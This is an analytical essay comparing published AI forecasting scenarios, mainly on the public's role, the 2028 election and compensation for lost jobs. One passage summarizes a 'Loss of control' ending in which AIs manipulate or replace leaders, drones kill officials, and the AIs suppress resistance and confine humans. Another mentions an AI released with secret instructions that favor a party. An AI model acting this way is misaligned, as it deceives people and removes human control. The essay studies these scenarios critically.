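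Deepfakes of the President and lobbying by the large companies then lead America to restrict the publication of powerful models. Voters have no visible part in the decision. In the gentler ending, a European company builds a competitive system, and people who dislike the American products can often switch to it, which helps keep it in business. In the harsher ending, "Silicon blackmail", office workers have to use the large companies' tools because there is no alternative. Europe's dependence gives the companies leverage, and they threaten to leave unless it weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, and the companies begin to pull out. Communities that have lost work to AI protest, but the story ends before anyone responds.

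*Plateau* has the most relaxed public. In its happier ending, "A bright winter", AI slows down because a huge training run disappoints and investors pull out. Voters play no part in the slowdown. Local groups had already begun pooling computers to adapt free models to their own languages and communities. They are the only ordinary people in the five scenarios who deliberately help build AI. The slower pace gives most people time to adjust, and by 2029 they see AI as one more tool.

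### Life under the machines

Both endings of *Take-off* begin in 2030, when AI systems effectively run whole organizations and managers mostly approve the AIs' recommendations. In "Loss of control", drones kill dozens of political and business leaders in a single day in 2032. Countries hold emergency elections, but voting no longer decides anything. The AIs have been manipulating or replacing the people in power, so every new leader pushes for the same rapid construction of robots. People sometimes resist later, but the AIs easily suppress them. A few AIs that care about humans set aside protected areas, together the size of North America. The remaining people, who number 220 million by 2196, live there in comfort but may not leave.

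People fare much better in "The cognitive revolution". At first the AIs calm public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, and companies offer such absorbing personal entertainment that many people partly withdraw from civic life. Later, the AIs consult people regularly. In 2032, humanity agrees that it should decide what kind of future it wants before going any further, and chooses to slow progress. This is the only ending by the Centre for Future Generations in which people in general choose a slower pace. The choice is slightly suspicious, since the same people had lost interest in politics two years earlier, and the AIs that host the discussion no longer act only in human interests.

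### When a backlash makes things worse

Barak thinks the AI transition is more likely to go well than badly. If it goes badly, he expects a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems add up. His example begins with large job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public opinion of AI worsens, and data center construction slows. Computing power runs short, so AI companies keep more of it for their most profitable clients, and the gap between people with good AI and everyone else widens. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage.

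The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. Only AI companies' researchers and national security agencies use the best systems, and rumors spread about what those systems can do. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret program. Barak ends the scenario when one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

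Public anger pushes events in this story in a direction nobody wanted. It slows construction, which doesn't bring back anyone's job and makes good AI harder to get. Barak doesn't explain how the change in opinion has this effect, though angry voters, town councils and nervous investors could each slow construction. The backlash also may not be essential to the disaster. Without it, terrorists could still attack and the government could still panic, although computing power would be less scarce and there would be one less reason to hoard it.

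Elsewhere in the same essay, Barak relies on the public to prevent a permanent underclass, which some people fear will trap most families if AGI makes human labor worthless. He considers this outcome "not tenable" as long as America remains a democracy, because dislike of AI crosses party lines and a government would have to help if most voters were in economic pain. He would prefer that the government plan this help in advance rather than improvise it during a backlash. His argument depends on democracy surviving, which he also worries about. Human officials sometimes leak documents or resign when a government orders them to go after its opponents, and AI officials might do neither.

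Barak wants companies to keep releasing their best models widely, and in his story the secret race begins after the government stops them. He writes for himself, but his employer, OpenAI, sells such models. A reader who favors a pause could write an equally plausible story in which the slowdown in construction gives everyone time to prevent the attack.

### Comparing the stories

The table includes both endings of *AI 2027* for comparison. Each role refers to the story's main decision about AI.

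| Scenario | Public's role | Main public action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Placated | Supports talks with China | The race continues. |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Constraint, perhaps decisive | Turns on AI after the leak | Pressure helps to tip the committee's vote. |
| *AI 2040* | Constraint, perhaps decisive | Demands action on AI | The President makes a deal to slow down, though many people want a shutdown. |
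| *Plateau*, "A bright winter" | Absent | Uses and adapts AI tools | Technical limits and investors slow AI down. |
| *Plateau*, "Decentralised mayhem" | Absent | Protests after a wave of hacking | Nobody can recall the model. |
| *Big AI*, "The agent economy" | Absent | Buys agents, sometimes from smaller rivals | Alternatives to the American companies survive. |
| *Big AI*, "Silicon blackmail" | Absent | Protests over lost work and exclusion | The story ends without a response. |
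| *Diplomacy*, both endings | Constraint | Fears AI, and millions refuse to use it | Releases pause, but research goes on. |
| *Arms race*, both endings | Absent | Protests against secrecy | Little changes. |
| *Take-off*, "The cognitive revolution" | Placated, later perhaps decisive | Protests, withdraws, then joins a global discussion | Progress slows by agreement in 2032. |
| *Take-off*, "Loss of control" | Placated, then absent | Protests, votes and later resists | The AIs keep control. |
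| Windows on Theory, "hot mess" | Constraint | Turns against AI over job losses | Data center construction slows, which adds to the disorder. |

The views in these rows are not independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland both advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios, and Barak discusses *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* in his essay. The writers read and comment on one another's work, which may partly explain why several stories have a public that gets angry but has little effect.

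The author's purpose explains some of the differences. Alexander hopes that readers of *AI 2040* will compare any politician's AI proposal with Plan A and demand something at least as good, so it makes sense that voters in the story can learn and make demands. The Centre for Future Generations writes for policymakers, and the officials it portrays negotiate, regulate and hold summits, while the public is mostly a source of pressure they have to manage. Barak is writing a warning, so his public has to be able to do damage. Purpose doesn't explain all of the differences, because the happiest and the most miserable publics in the table both come from *Take-off*, and its endings were written for the same purpose.

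Slower progress doesn't reliably give the public more influence. People have the most time to organize in *Plateau* and *Big AI*, yet they play no part in the main decision in any of the four endings. They achieve more in *Diplomacy*, where AI is already speeding up its own development, because one incident frightens everybody while governments are still undecided. Even in *AI 2040*, the pressure that matters builds before the slowdown begins. Barak similarly notes that real societies reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. When a problem is slow and diffuse, people can feel little urgency to act even though they have plenty of time.

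How much ordinary people matter depends heavily on their country. American voters and workers at least worry the American President, who makes or shares most of the big decisions. In the five scenarios, Europeans can refuse AI products or switch to local ones, but their governments spend much of the time reacting to Washington. The Chinese public barely appears, since China acts through its leaders and companies. Barak mentions it mainly because its greater enthusiasm for AI could help China in the race. Under Plan A, the United States might build data centers in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, so that each power could destroy the other's without starting a world war. At least one critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept this. Countries outside the two great powers get a share of the wealth and a place in an arrangement Alexander describes as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting".

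## How do elections and parties work inside the scenarios?

The United States will elect its next president on November 7, 2028. How much voters can decide depends on how far AI has advanced by then. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds superintelligence in April 2028, seven months before the vote. In *AI 2040*, AI would take over all AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened, so the winner has about a year in office to intervene. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for when AI takes over all AI research is the end of 2028, between the election and the inauguration.

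A third story, "Imagine", by the American think tank New Consensus, has no superintelligence. In it, AI takes so many jobs in 2028 that voters elect a president from outside both parties.

### The Vice President's comeback

In *AI 2027*, the Vice President is far behind in the polls in March 2028, just before Super Tuesday, when many states hold primaries. OpenBrain's net approval is about −20 percent. To counter his administration's record of pushing AI forward, he campaigns on having stopped OpenBrain from creating dangerous superintelligence.

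This is true but incomplete. The Oversight Committee does vote to slow down in October 2027, but the following February the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", which is to build superintelligence fast and use it to overpower China. OpenBrain has its superintelligence two months later. The President tells the public in May, when most states have normally held their primaries.

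The other candidates offer much the same as the Vice President. They all support a safety net for people who lose their jobs, promise to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and want some combination of beating China and staying safe. By May both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. Most voters want AI to stop, but no candidate in the story promises to stop it. That is odd, because a politician losing a crowded primary has a strong incentive to offer what most people want.

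In AI 2027, the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027. For the 2024 presidential primaries, most Super Tuesday states had filing deadlines between November and January. On a similar schedule, an outsider would have to start a national campaign within weeks of the news, but a senator who was already running could change position.

The campaign also creates a problem for the Oversight Committee, which controls Safer-3, OpenBrain's best system in March. Safer-3 could be the greatest campaign adviser in the world, but the committee's members don't all support the same candidate. They are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. None of them can consult the AI in secret, because they can all read each other's conversations with it. Some argue that the government should at least be able to ask which policies people want, since that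 would benefit the people as well as its own chances. Others reply that the same argument applies to its opponents. The committee eventually gives both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle if it didn't.

Equal access to the AI still favors the government. Both campaigns can ask it which policies would be popular, but only the President can carry them out. The opposition can at best use the same advice to deny him the credit. The small version of Safer-4 released to the public in May has secret instructions and probably also helps the President's party, whose record on AI is at stake. Rules about campaign advice don't offset that advantage. A candidate from outside the two major parties would apparently get no access.

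The United States and China agree to the treaty in July, partly because the public supports a deal, and the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply. He leads by five points by September and wins easily in November. The election works as it should up to a point, because an unpopular government changes its policies and voters reward it. But primary voters have to choose before any of this happens, because the Vice President accepts his nomination in May, at a convention the scenario sets well before parties normally hold theirs.

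Superintelligence already exists by the November election, so voters have no say in whether to build it and only a limited say in who should control it. The Vice President never fully answers that second question at town halls, but his opponent wants Congress in charge, so a vote for the opponent is a vote to take the AIs away from the committee. However, voters know very little about the committee and nothing about the secret bargain behind the treaty.

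It's also unclear whether the opponent could keep that promise. Government officials hold only about half the committee's seats, and the scenario doesn't specify whether a new president could dismiss the executives. According to an appendix, Congress couldn't do much if all the AIs in government, industry and the military opposed it, but it could have real influence if the committee split. Voters' power over the AIs therefore depends on a split among people they mostly didn't elect. The committee also decides whether the election is fair. Few of its members support the opposition candidate, but enough of them vote for a fair contest in 2028. They would have little reason to do so again in 2032 besides conscience and the fear of a leak.

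### Several plans and one president

When the 2028 campaign begins in *AI 2040*, companies haven't yet automated their own research. According to the year-by-year summary in Ryuta Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that doesn't fundamentally change the situation, and in 2028 the data centers under construction cost twice the American military budget. People keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI. The candidates respond with "increasingly dramatic ideas", a phrase from the scenario that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project blog.

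*The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, a summary by the AI education company SmarterX, describes the candidates facing five plans during the campaign. Hamamoto places the choice among them in 2029, after the winner has taken office. Both accounts can be right if the candidates argue over the plans and the winner then picks one. Hamamoto also lists how likely five of the authors think each path is, including a variant of Plan C that relies on domestic regulation.

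| Plan | What America does | Authors' odds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China to slow AI development, with inspections on both sides | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese projects and spends the longer lead on safety | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buys time with domestic regulation and export controls | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company give up some of its lead for safety | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25–50% |
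| S | Halts progress for at least a few years | No separate estimate |

The 5 to 20 percent that Rodriguez and Cox reported was for Plan A "or something like it". The authors think the race is the most likely path. Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public in the story to demand the shutdown. It is the only plan the authors don't give its own odds; they count it under "other".

The online version of the story lets the reader pick one of five plans from a diagram. All of the resulting paths follow the same campaign. The election makes AI policy urgent but does not determine what the policy will be.

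In Plan C, the president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. The talks fail because America won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centers. The leading company pauses for a while, its competitors catch up, and the companies go back to using AI to build smarter AI. People who had voted for strict rules would get only a short pause by one company.

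On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the president who picks Plan A a "hypothetical wise statesman". The low odds for Plan A suggest that the authors don't count on an election to produce one.

The reader who quoted the line about dramatic ideas thinks the list of plans omits an obvious one, a government takeover of the AI companies. If AI is the main issue and people dislike the companies, the reader argues, candidates will try to outdo each other, and the one with the simplest solution, a takeover, will win. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, already gives presidents some power over private industry, and Prohibition shows that the country is capable of drastic measures. Plan B comes close, since it merges the major American laboratories into one project that the president ultimately controls. But it does so to beat China, while the reader expects a takeover because it would win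 votes.

The same reader doubts that presidential candidates would see AI and China as one problem. A politician who hasn't accepted that there is a race to superintelligence has no reason to connect them, and could promise to punish the AI companies without mentioning Beijing. In both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, the candidates already share much of the authors' view of the problem.

### An engineer beats both parties

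In "Imagine", the government does take over AI companies, and the president who does it becomes very popular. Kate Park, a 46-year-old engineer at General Motors, loses her job when the company closes its electric vehicle division and replaces most of its engineers with AI. A local news crew films her angry two-minute speech outside the building, and the video gets 100 million views in two days. She then spends two years traveling the country, talking to union leaders, mayors and factory managers, often on a livestream.

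In one scenario, the economy loses several hundred thousand jobs in most months of 2028. The big AI companies fail because free models are practically as good as the ones they sell, and their debts ruin the banks that financed them. Heat waves and floods make the crisis worse. The Democrats offer modest reforms, the Republicans campaign loudly about the border, and Park becomes the first independent president since George Washington.

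Park thinks it's amazing that machines will eventually do most jobs, and she wants the country to own those machines and use them to build electric cars, steel plants and a clean power grid. Her election therefore decides who owns the technology, and the pace of development never becomes an issue. The companies she wants to take over are insolvent, so her task is easier than seizing a healthy company such as OpenBrain, which is worth $10 trillion by early 2028 in *AI 2027*.

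It seems unlikely that both parties would stand aside while this happened. When an outsider becomes popular, one of the major parties usually copies the outsider's program or nominates the outsider. The Democrats took up the Populists' demand for silver money in 1896, and the Republicans nominated Donald Trump in 2016. Independents also do badly under the American system. Ross Perot won 19 percent of the vote in 1992 without carrying a single state, and if no candidate has a majority in the Electoral College, the president is chosen by the House of Representatives, where Park would have no party to vote for her. But a candidate with no party can adopt all of the program that New Consensus is promoting, which Park calls the Mission for America.

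### Congress and the president's powers

Park announces in the first week of her transition that the failed banks and AI companies will become public institutions, although a president-elect has no legal powers until January. The rest of her program needs Congress. She holds stadium rallies where she asks voters to pledge to replace politicians who block it, and she recruits an independent challenger in every district whose representative opposes her. But the next regular House elections aren't until November 2030, and "Imagine" ends in May 2029, with the country waiting to see what Congress will do. "Imagine" describes the aftermath of the election more realistically than *AI 2027* does, although its account of how Park wins is far-fetched.

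In the scenario, the two governments agree to their treaty in July and start replacing computer chips soon after, with no mention of the Senate. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. In 2010 the Senate took more than eight months to approve New START, a far less ambitious nuclear weapons agreement with Russia. At that speed, the Senate would still be debating the scenario's treaty on Election Day. The opposition candidate could make it a campaign issue and demand to see how the two AIs had designed its enforcement. This would give voters a second chance to influence the main decision, but the scenario doesn't include it.

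A president can avoid the Senate by making a deal that isn't formally a treaty, but then the next president can abandon it. Barack Obama never submitted the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the deal barely lasted two years. Plan A would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036, and a candidate in either could campaign against it.

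Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the American president in the scenario can act far too freely. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers. Congress makes the laws and controls spending, courts hear disputes over property and the Constitution, and states influence energy and construction. "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus," he writes. He cites the scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership.

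These objections work well against a forecast but are somewhat weaker against a recommendation, since the authors can reply that Congress ought to pass the necessary laws. Congress can also move quickly when frightened, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks. In *AI 2040*, the president acts after a series of alarming AI systems, which might frighten Congress too. But the AI companies are happy with the path they are on and would have a great deal of money to spend on changing legislators' minds.

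The real Congress has so far behaved much like the one in *AI 2040* that passes an ineffective transparency act. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that members from across the political spectrum have introduced hundreds of AI bills, few of which have passed. Because a bill can raise a politician's profile without becoming law, the number of bills may reflect ambition more than how close Congress is to regulating AI.

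### What analysts expect of the real race

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He admits that most Americans will probably find this absurd. AI was a "total nonfactor" in 2024, and it didn't appear on what was then Gallup's latest list of voters' most important issues. He reasons that AI is already deeply unpopular, has only recently begun to affect daily life, and will cause disruption much sooner than most people think.

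The day after the 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *Special Edition* that AI was already the number-one issue of the 2028 race. He compared the race to 1932, when industrialization had left millions of people feeling powerless and Franklin Roosevelt offered them a new social contract. The comparison fits "Imagine", in which Park revives a Depression-era lending agency, starts a new Civilian Conservation Corps and takes over companies like OpenAI. But Roosevelt was the Democratic nominee, so 1932 is also an example of a major party winning an election that an angry outsider might have won.

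Others agree with McGuire and Lehane. Paul Roetzer, founder of SmarterX, says AI will dominate the 2028 election. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told NOTUS that AI policy would be "a decisive issue", and a Fox News opinion piece predicts that the election will hinge on AI.

An OpenAI executive, a progressive congressman and a Fox News columnist notably expect the same thing, but people who work on AI, or want to regulate it, tend to overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. It is also unclear from these forecasts which policies would benefit. Lehane himself thinks the issues that will define the campaign may not be visible yet.

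The likely candidates have been more cautious than these predictions would suggest. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, August 2026) described leading Democrats avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause. Candidates from both parties in that year's midterms were quicker to embrace ideas like a pause on new data centers, because voters had turned sharply against data centers. So at that point, politicians' positions depended less on their party than on how soon they faced an election.

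Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was the exception among the likely presidential candidates because she supported a moratorium on data centers. A moratorium would stop construction but leave existing AI running, so it falls short of the shutdown that many voters want in *AI 2040*. But it comes closer to stopping AI than anything the candidates promise in *AI 2027*, and it came more than a year before that story's primaries. *AI 2027* probably underestimated how soon an ambitious politician would take such a position.

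Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, warned Democrats through Axios that Vice President JD Vance might back a moratorium before they did, which would make them look slow. Carlson was speculating, and he may have said it mainly to frighten his own side. But in *AI 2027*, which Vance has read, the fictional Vice President wins with a similar strategy, distancing himself from his administration's enthusiasm for AI and campaigning on restraint.

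### Do the primaries matter?

The online essay *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* argues that by the general election, every candidate will routinely talk cautiously about AI. It concludes that voters who want a president with real concerns about AI must choose one in the primaries. Both nominations are open, since neither party has an incumbent who can run again. The essay says the time to find such candidates, or to persuade existing ones, is before the end of 2027.

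The campaign in *AI 2027* fits the argument well. By the spring of 2028, all the candidates promise safety and toughness, and voters can't tell who means it. Differences in how worried the candidates really are could affect how the winner treats the committee, but *AI 2027* covers the primaries in only a few sentences. The candidates' character matters even more in *AI 2040*, because the same campaign can lead to a president who calls Beijing or one who races.

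Some readers of the essay replied that AI changes very few votes because people dislike it but care much more about other things. One expected arguments about immigration and visas for skilled workers to outweigh worries about AI and jobs, and thought hacking incidents would directly affect too few people to matter. If these readers are right, a candidate could win either nomination without having thought seriously about AI, and the campaigns in all three stories focus on it too much.

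The essay acknowledges that few voters saw AI as a top concern at the time, but its argument is about what might happen. Public opinion can shift very fast, as it did just before the COVID-19 lockdowns. Voters' main concerns are also so scattered that AI could rank alongside immigration without a majority naming it. *AI 2027* makes a similar assumption in its slowdown ending, where AI tops Gallup's list with only 20 percent. An even smaller group could matter if it voted together in a crowded primary, where a candidate can win a state with a third of the vote or less.

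Candidates may also respond to AI before it affects how people vote. If AI becomes a prominent issue, they will hire advisers who understand it and give speeches about it, and some may come to believe what they are saying. This is plausible but hard to check, because candidates sound the same whether or not they believe what they say.

Another reader feared that a presidential candidate who talked about AI safety would use the issue to attack the other party, and that half the country would then oppose AI safety on principle. The essay's author thought this could easily happen if one party, more likely the Democrats, took up the cause first. None of the three stories has such a partisan split. In *AI 2027* the parties make nearly the same promises, and in "Imagine" neither party has much to offer. A split would make the treaty in *AI 2027* and Plan A in *AI 2040* much harder to keep, because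 a change of party in the White House could end either one.

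## What do the scenarios say about lost jobs and compensation?

In *AI 2027*, AI takes jobs for more than a year before the candidates promise a safety net for people put out of work. The government's early offers of help don't prevent the backlash of October 2027, but its later ones work so well that people are "happy to be replaced".

### From junior programmers to everyone

AI 2027 predicts that junior software engineers will suffer first, in late 2026, while business gurus tell job seekers that knowing how to use AI is the most important skill to list on a résumé. In January 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain is paying billions of dollars to people who record themselves solving long tasks, and it uses the recordings to train its next system. By July, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, but consultants who help businesses adopt AI are doing very well. Nearly every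 white-collar profession has several credible startups promising to disrupt it.

In *AI 2027*, AI does 25 percent of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37 percent of American jobs could be done entirely from home. If *AI 2027* means jobs like those, AI has taken over about 9 percent of all jobs (0.25 × 0.37) in three years, and most of the people who used to do them must have found other work, retired or stopped looking. That is possible, since AI also creates jobs in the story and companies can shrink by not replacing people who leave. But people who take worse jobs or give up looking don't count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate could greatly understate the number of angry workers.

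Physical work lasts longer. In the slowdown ending, robots are good enough to take some jobs in May 2028, but they are scarce and the Pentagon gets the first ones. Factories are still hiring people, and AIs watch each worker through a camera and explain how to install every part. A laid-off accountant could get one of these jobs, which involve building the robots that will eventually replace factory workers.

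| Date in *AI 2027* | Jobs | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Junior software engineers struggle. | None mentioned |
| August 2027 | Companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers. | Job training and unemployment insurance |
| Late 2027, slowdown ending | AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs. | A few payments to displaced workers, similar to the COVID checks |
| May 2028, slowdown ending | Job losses have been accelerating since February. | Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. |
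| Later in 2028, both endings | People lose their jobs and are happy about it. | Politicians are unusually generous, on the AI's advice. |
| 2029, both endings | Some people have makeshift government jobs or pretend to work. | A generous or luxurious basic income |

*AI 2027* doesn't give a dollar amount for its payments. The real COVID payments totaled $3,200 per adult in three installments, less than three weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker. It is plausible that a few checks of that size wouldn't calm someone whose profession was disappearing. The speed of the scenario's payments is also plausible, because Congress passed the first COVID payments within weeks of the lockdowns.

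The basic income is much larger. In the slowdown ending, people start to see in 2029 that within a few years almost all the government's revenue will come from taxing AI companies, or perhaps from nationalizing them. The story compares this future America to a poor country with giant oil fields. Such a government could afford to be generous, but it would no longer need its citizens' work for revenue.

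### A boom or a recession

In both endings, people lose their jobs during a boom. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario with a much worse economy, which Euronews (2026) summarized. In it, white-collar workers who lose their jobs move into trades and lower-paid work, where the extra competition pushes down wages. AI creates some new jobs, but they pay a fraction of what the old ones did. The United States is in recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10 percent in 2028. "Imagine", in which Kate Park becomes president, also has mass layoffs and a financial crisis.

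The scenarios differ mainly in who gets the money. Laid-off workers spend less, and the businesses that sell to them lose sales, unless the government or a new employer replaces the lost income. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows how much there might be to share. In its extreme scenario, which it compares with stories such as *AI 2027*, the American economy is 32 percent larger by 2030. White-collar employment falls by more than 20 percent, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

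Suppose the economy without AI would produce $100, of which workers get $60 and investors $40. With AI it produces $132. Workers get 45 percent of that, or about $59, so as a group they earn almost as much as they would have without AI. Investors' income rises from $40 to about $73. The government could therefore compensate every displaced office worker by taxing part of the investors' gains and still leave investors much richer. Axios notes that the scenarios don't capture political obstacles, so they don't show whether voters could get such a tax through Congress.

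*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out three views: AI could hollow out jobs, gradually reshape them or create entirely new ones. It could also do all three at once, as in *AI 2027*. Tawil argues that governments have reason to start acting now whichever view is right. *AI 2027* supports this argument, since its government designs each program after the damage has begun.

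### How the citizen's dividend works

In *AI 2040*, companies are running 60 million AI agents around the clock at 20 times human speed by 2033, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. That is equivalent to 1.2 billion people working without sleep, or about seven times the American labor force. The AIs soon become able to do most white-collar jobs, and voters respond by creating the citizen's dividend.

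According to Astral Codex Ten, the dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, a year or two before the share of Americans with jobs falls to about 8 percent. Webull gives a lower figure of $1 million for 2035.

The money comes from limits on computing power. Under the deal with China, governments cap the total, and companies trade permits to use it. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that this system captures a large share of the wealth AI creates. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $50. If anyone could add more chips, companies would undercut one another until the price of the work fell toward $2, and their customers would get most of the benefit. Limiting permits keeps the work expensive, so a company would pay up to $48 an hour for permission to run the chip. The government can collect that money and divide it among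 its citizens.

The scenario pegs the dividend to compute because most other goods become so cheap that the buying power of a fixed dollar amount would soon change considerably. The dividend rises as factories make more chips, which in effect gives every citizen a share in whatever is driving the growth.

The plan depends on that growth. A payment of $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans costs $8.5 trillion, which is more than the federal government spent in 2025. But Rodriguez and Cox put growth in the scenario at about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, before governments cap it at one doubling a year. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog quotes a footnote in which the world economy and the average person's wealth both grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year. By comparison, China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year during its fastest decades.

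Even this doesn't fully explain the dividend's 64-fold increase between 2033 and 2035, because an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold in that time. Either citizens' share of the economy becomes 16 times larger, or much of the increase comes from the adjustment for falling prices. The second explanation probably accounts for a lot of it, since Astral Codex Ten describes all the amounts as adjusted for "extreme deflation". A person with $1.6 million could then buy a huge quantity of robot-made goods, but not necessarily a house by the sea. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses become even less affordable for the average person.

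The peg could also create a political problem. *AI 2040* is a plan to slow AI down by limiting compute, but by the mid-2030s most voters live on a payment that rises with compute. Voters who wanted a shutdown in 2028 would have a financial reason to want more AI by 2036, and a candidate could promise everyone a bigger dividend by raising the limit. This wouldn't work forever, since permit prices fall as governments issue more permits.

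### Do payments turn anger into acceptance?

In these scenarios, people lose their jobs, receive compensation and mostly stop objecting. Past job losses have changed how people vote. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) compared places in the United States that faced more or less new competition from Chinese imports. To separate China's effect from other causes of local industrial decline, it looked at which goods China was also selling to other rich countries. Counties with more exposure shifted toward the Republican candidate in presidential elections. In an earlier note, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won in 2016 if Chinese imports had grown half as much.

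Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, reached a similar result for industrial robots, estimating that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if workers' exposure to robots hadn't increased in the years just before the election. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other things could also have changed the result. It is more telling that he campaigned against trade and immigration and hardly mentioned robots. Workers who lose their jobs to machines may not blame the machines, although people in *AI 2027* blame AI from the beginning.

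Compensation appears to soften the reaction. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. He compared local job losses with the change in President George W. Bush's share of the vote between 2000 and 2004. Jobs lost to foreign competition reduced Bush's support more than jobs lost for other reasons, but the drop was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the scenarios, though places where more workers got help may also have differed in other ways. The scenarios also go further than the study, because in them compensation makes people happy rather than only reducing the loss of support.

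Perhaps Americans stayed angry because they got so little compensation. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced wages by about $549 a year per adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. A basic income that replaced the whole wage might do much better.

The closest real test was in 2020, when Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that more than two-thirds of eligible workers could get more from the benefits than they had earned at work. Trump also had his name printed on the stimulus checks. The payments weren't enough to get him reelected that November, but they may still have won him votes, because the pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of people and the $600 supplement had expired in July.

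Research on whether cash payments increase political support is mixed. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011), in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, studied a program for poor households in Uruguay. Eligibility depended on a score, so they could compare otherwise nearly identical families just above and just below the cutoff. Families who got the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one, and the effect lasted after the payments ended. Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, found no such effect for two large programs in Mexico, a health insurance program and a cash program.

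The difference may be in who gets the credit. Uruguay's program came from a newly elected government, while the Mexican programs followed fixed rules and had support from several parties. The basic income in *AI 2027* is more like the Mexican programs, because both parties promise it. Voters might welcome the money without feeling warmer toward the President or OpenBrain. In an American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments had little effect on recipients' politics. A nonprofit ran the experiment, so recipients had no politician to credit.

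Job training, the first offer in *AI 2027*, can also work. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Benjamin Hyman (2018) used the fact that some government investigators approve far more applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance than others. Approved applicants earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who were rejected. But they were retraining for jobs that continued to exist. In *AI 2027*, an AI that is better than people at all intellectual work is released only nine months after job training is announced, so many students would still be in class when it arrived.

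Even full compensation wouldn't necessarily make people happy to be replaced. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, followed German men over several years and found that losing a job hurt them far more than the lost income could explain. But Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they officially retired, although little else in their lives changed. Part of the misery seems to come from failing to do what others expect. If 92 percent of people have no job, as in *AI 2040*, there may be much less shame in it. The first people to lose their jobs would have the hardest time, and they are also the ones who could still vote or strike before AI became too powerful.

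A government that pays generously can therefore expect less anger, but the public probably won't be content within a few months. In both endings of *AI 2027*, a superhuman AI manages the change, and such an AI might do this much better than any human government. The public's happiness in the story depends more on this assumed skill than on anything known about voters.

### Jobs in 2026

In late 2026, the real job market partly resembles the one in *AI 2027*. The Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, though the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022,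 but it found no discernible fall in total employment.

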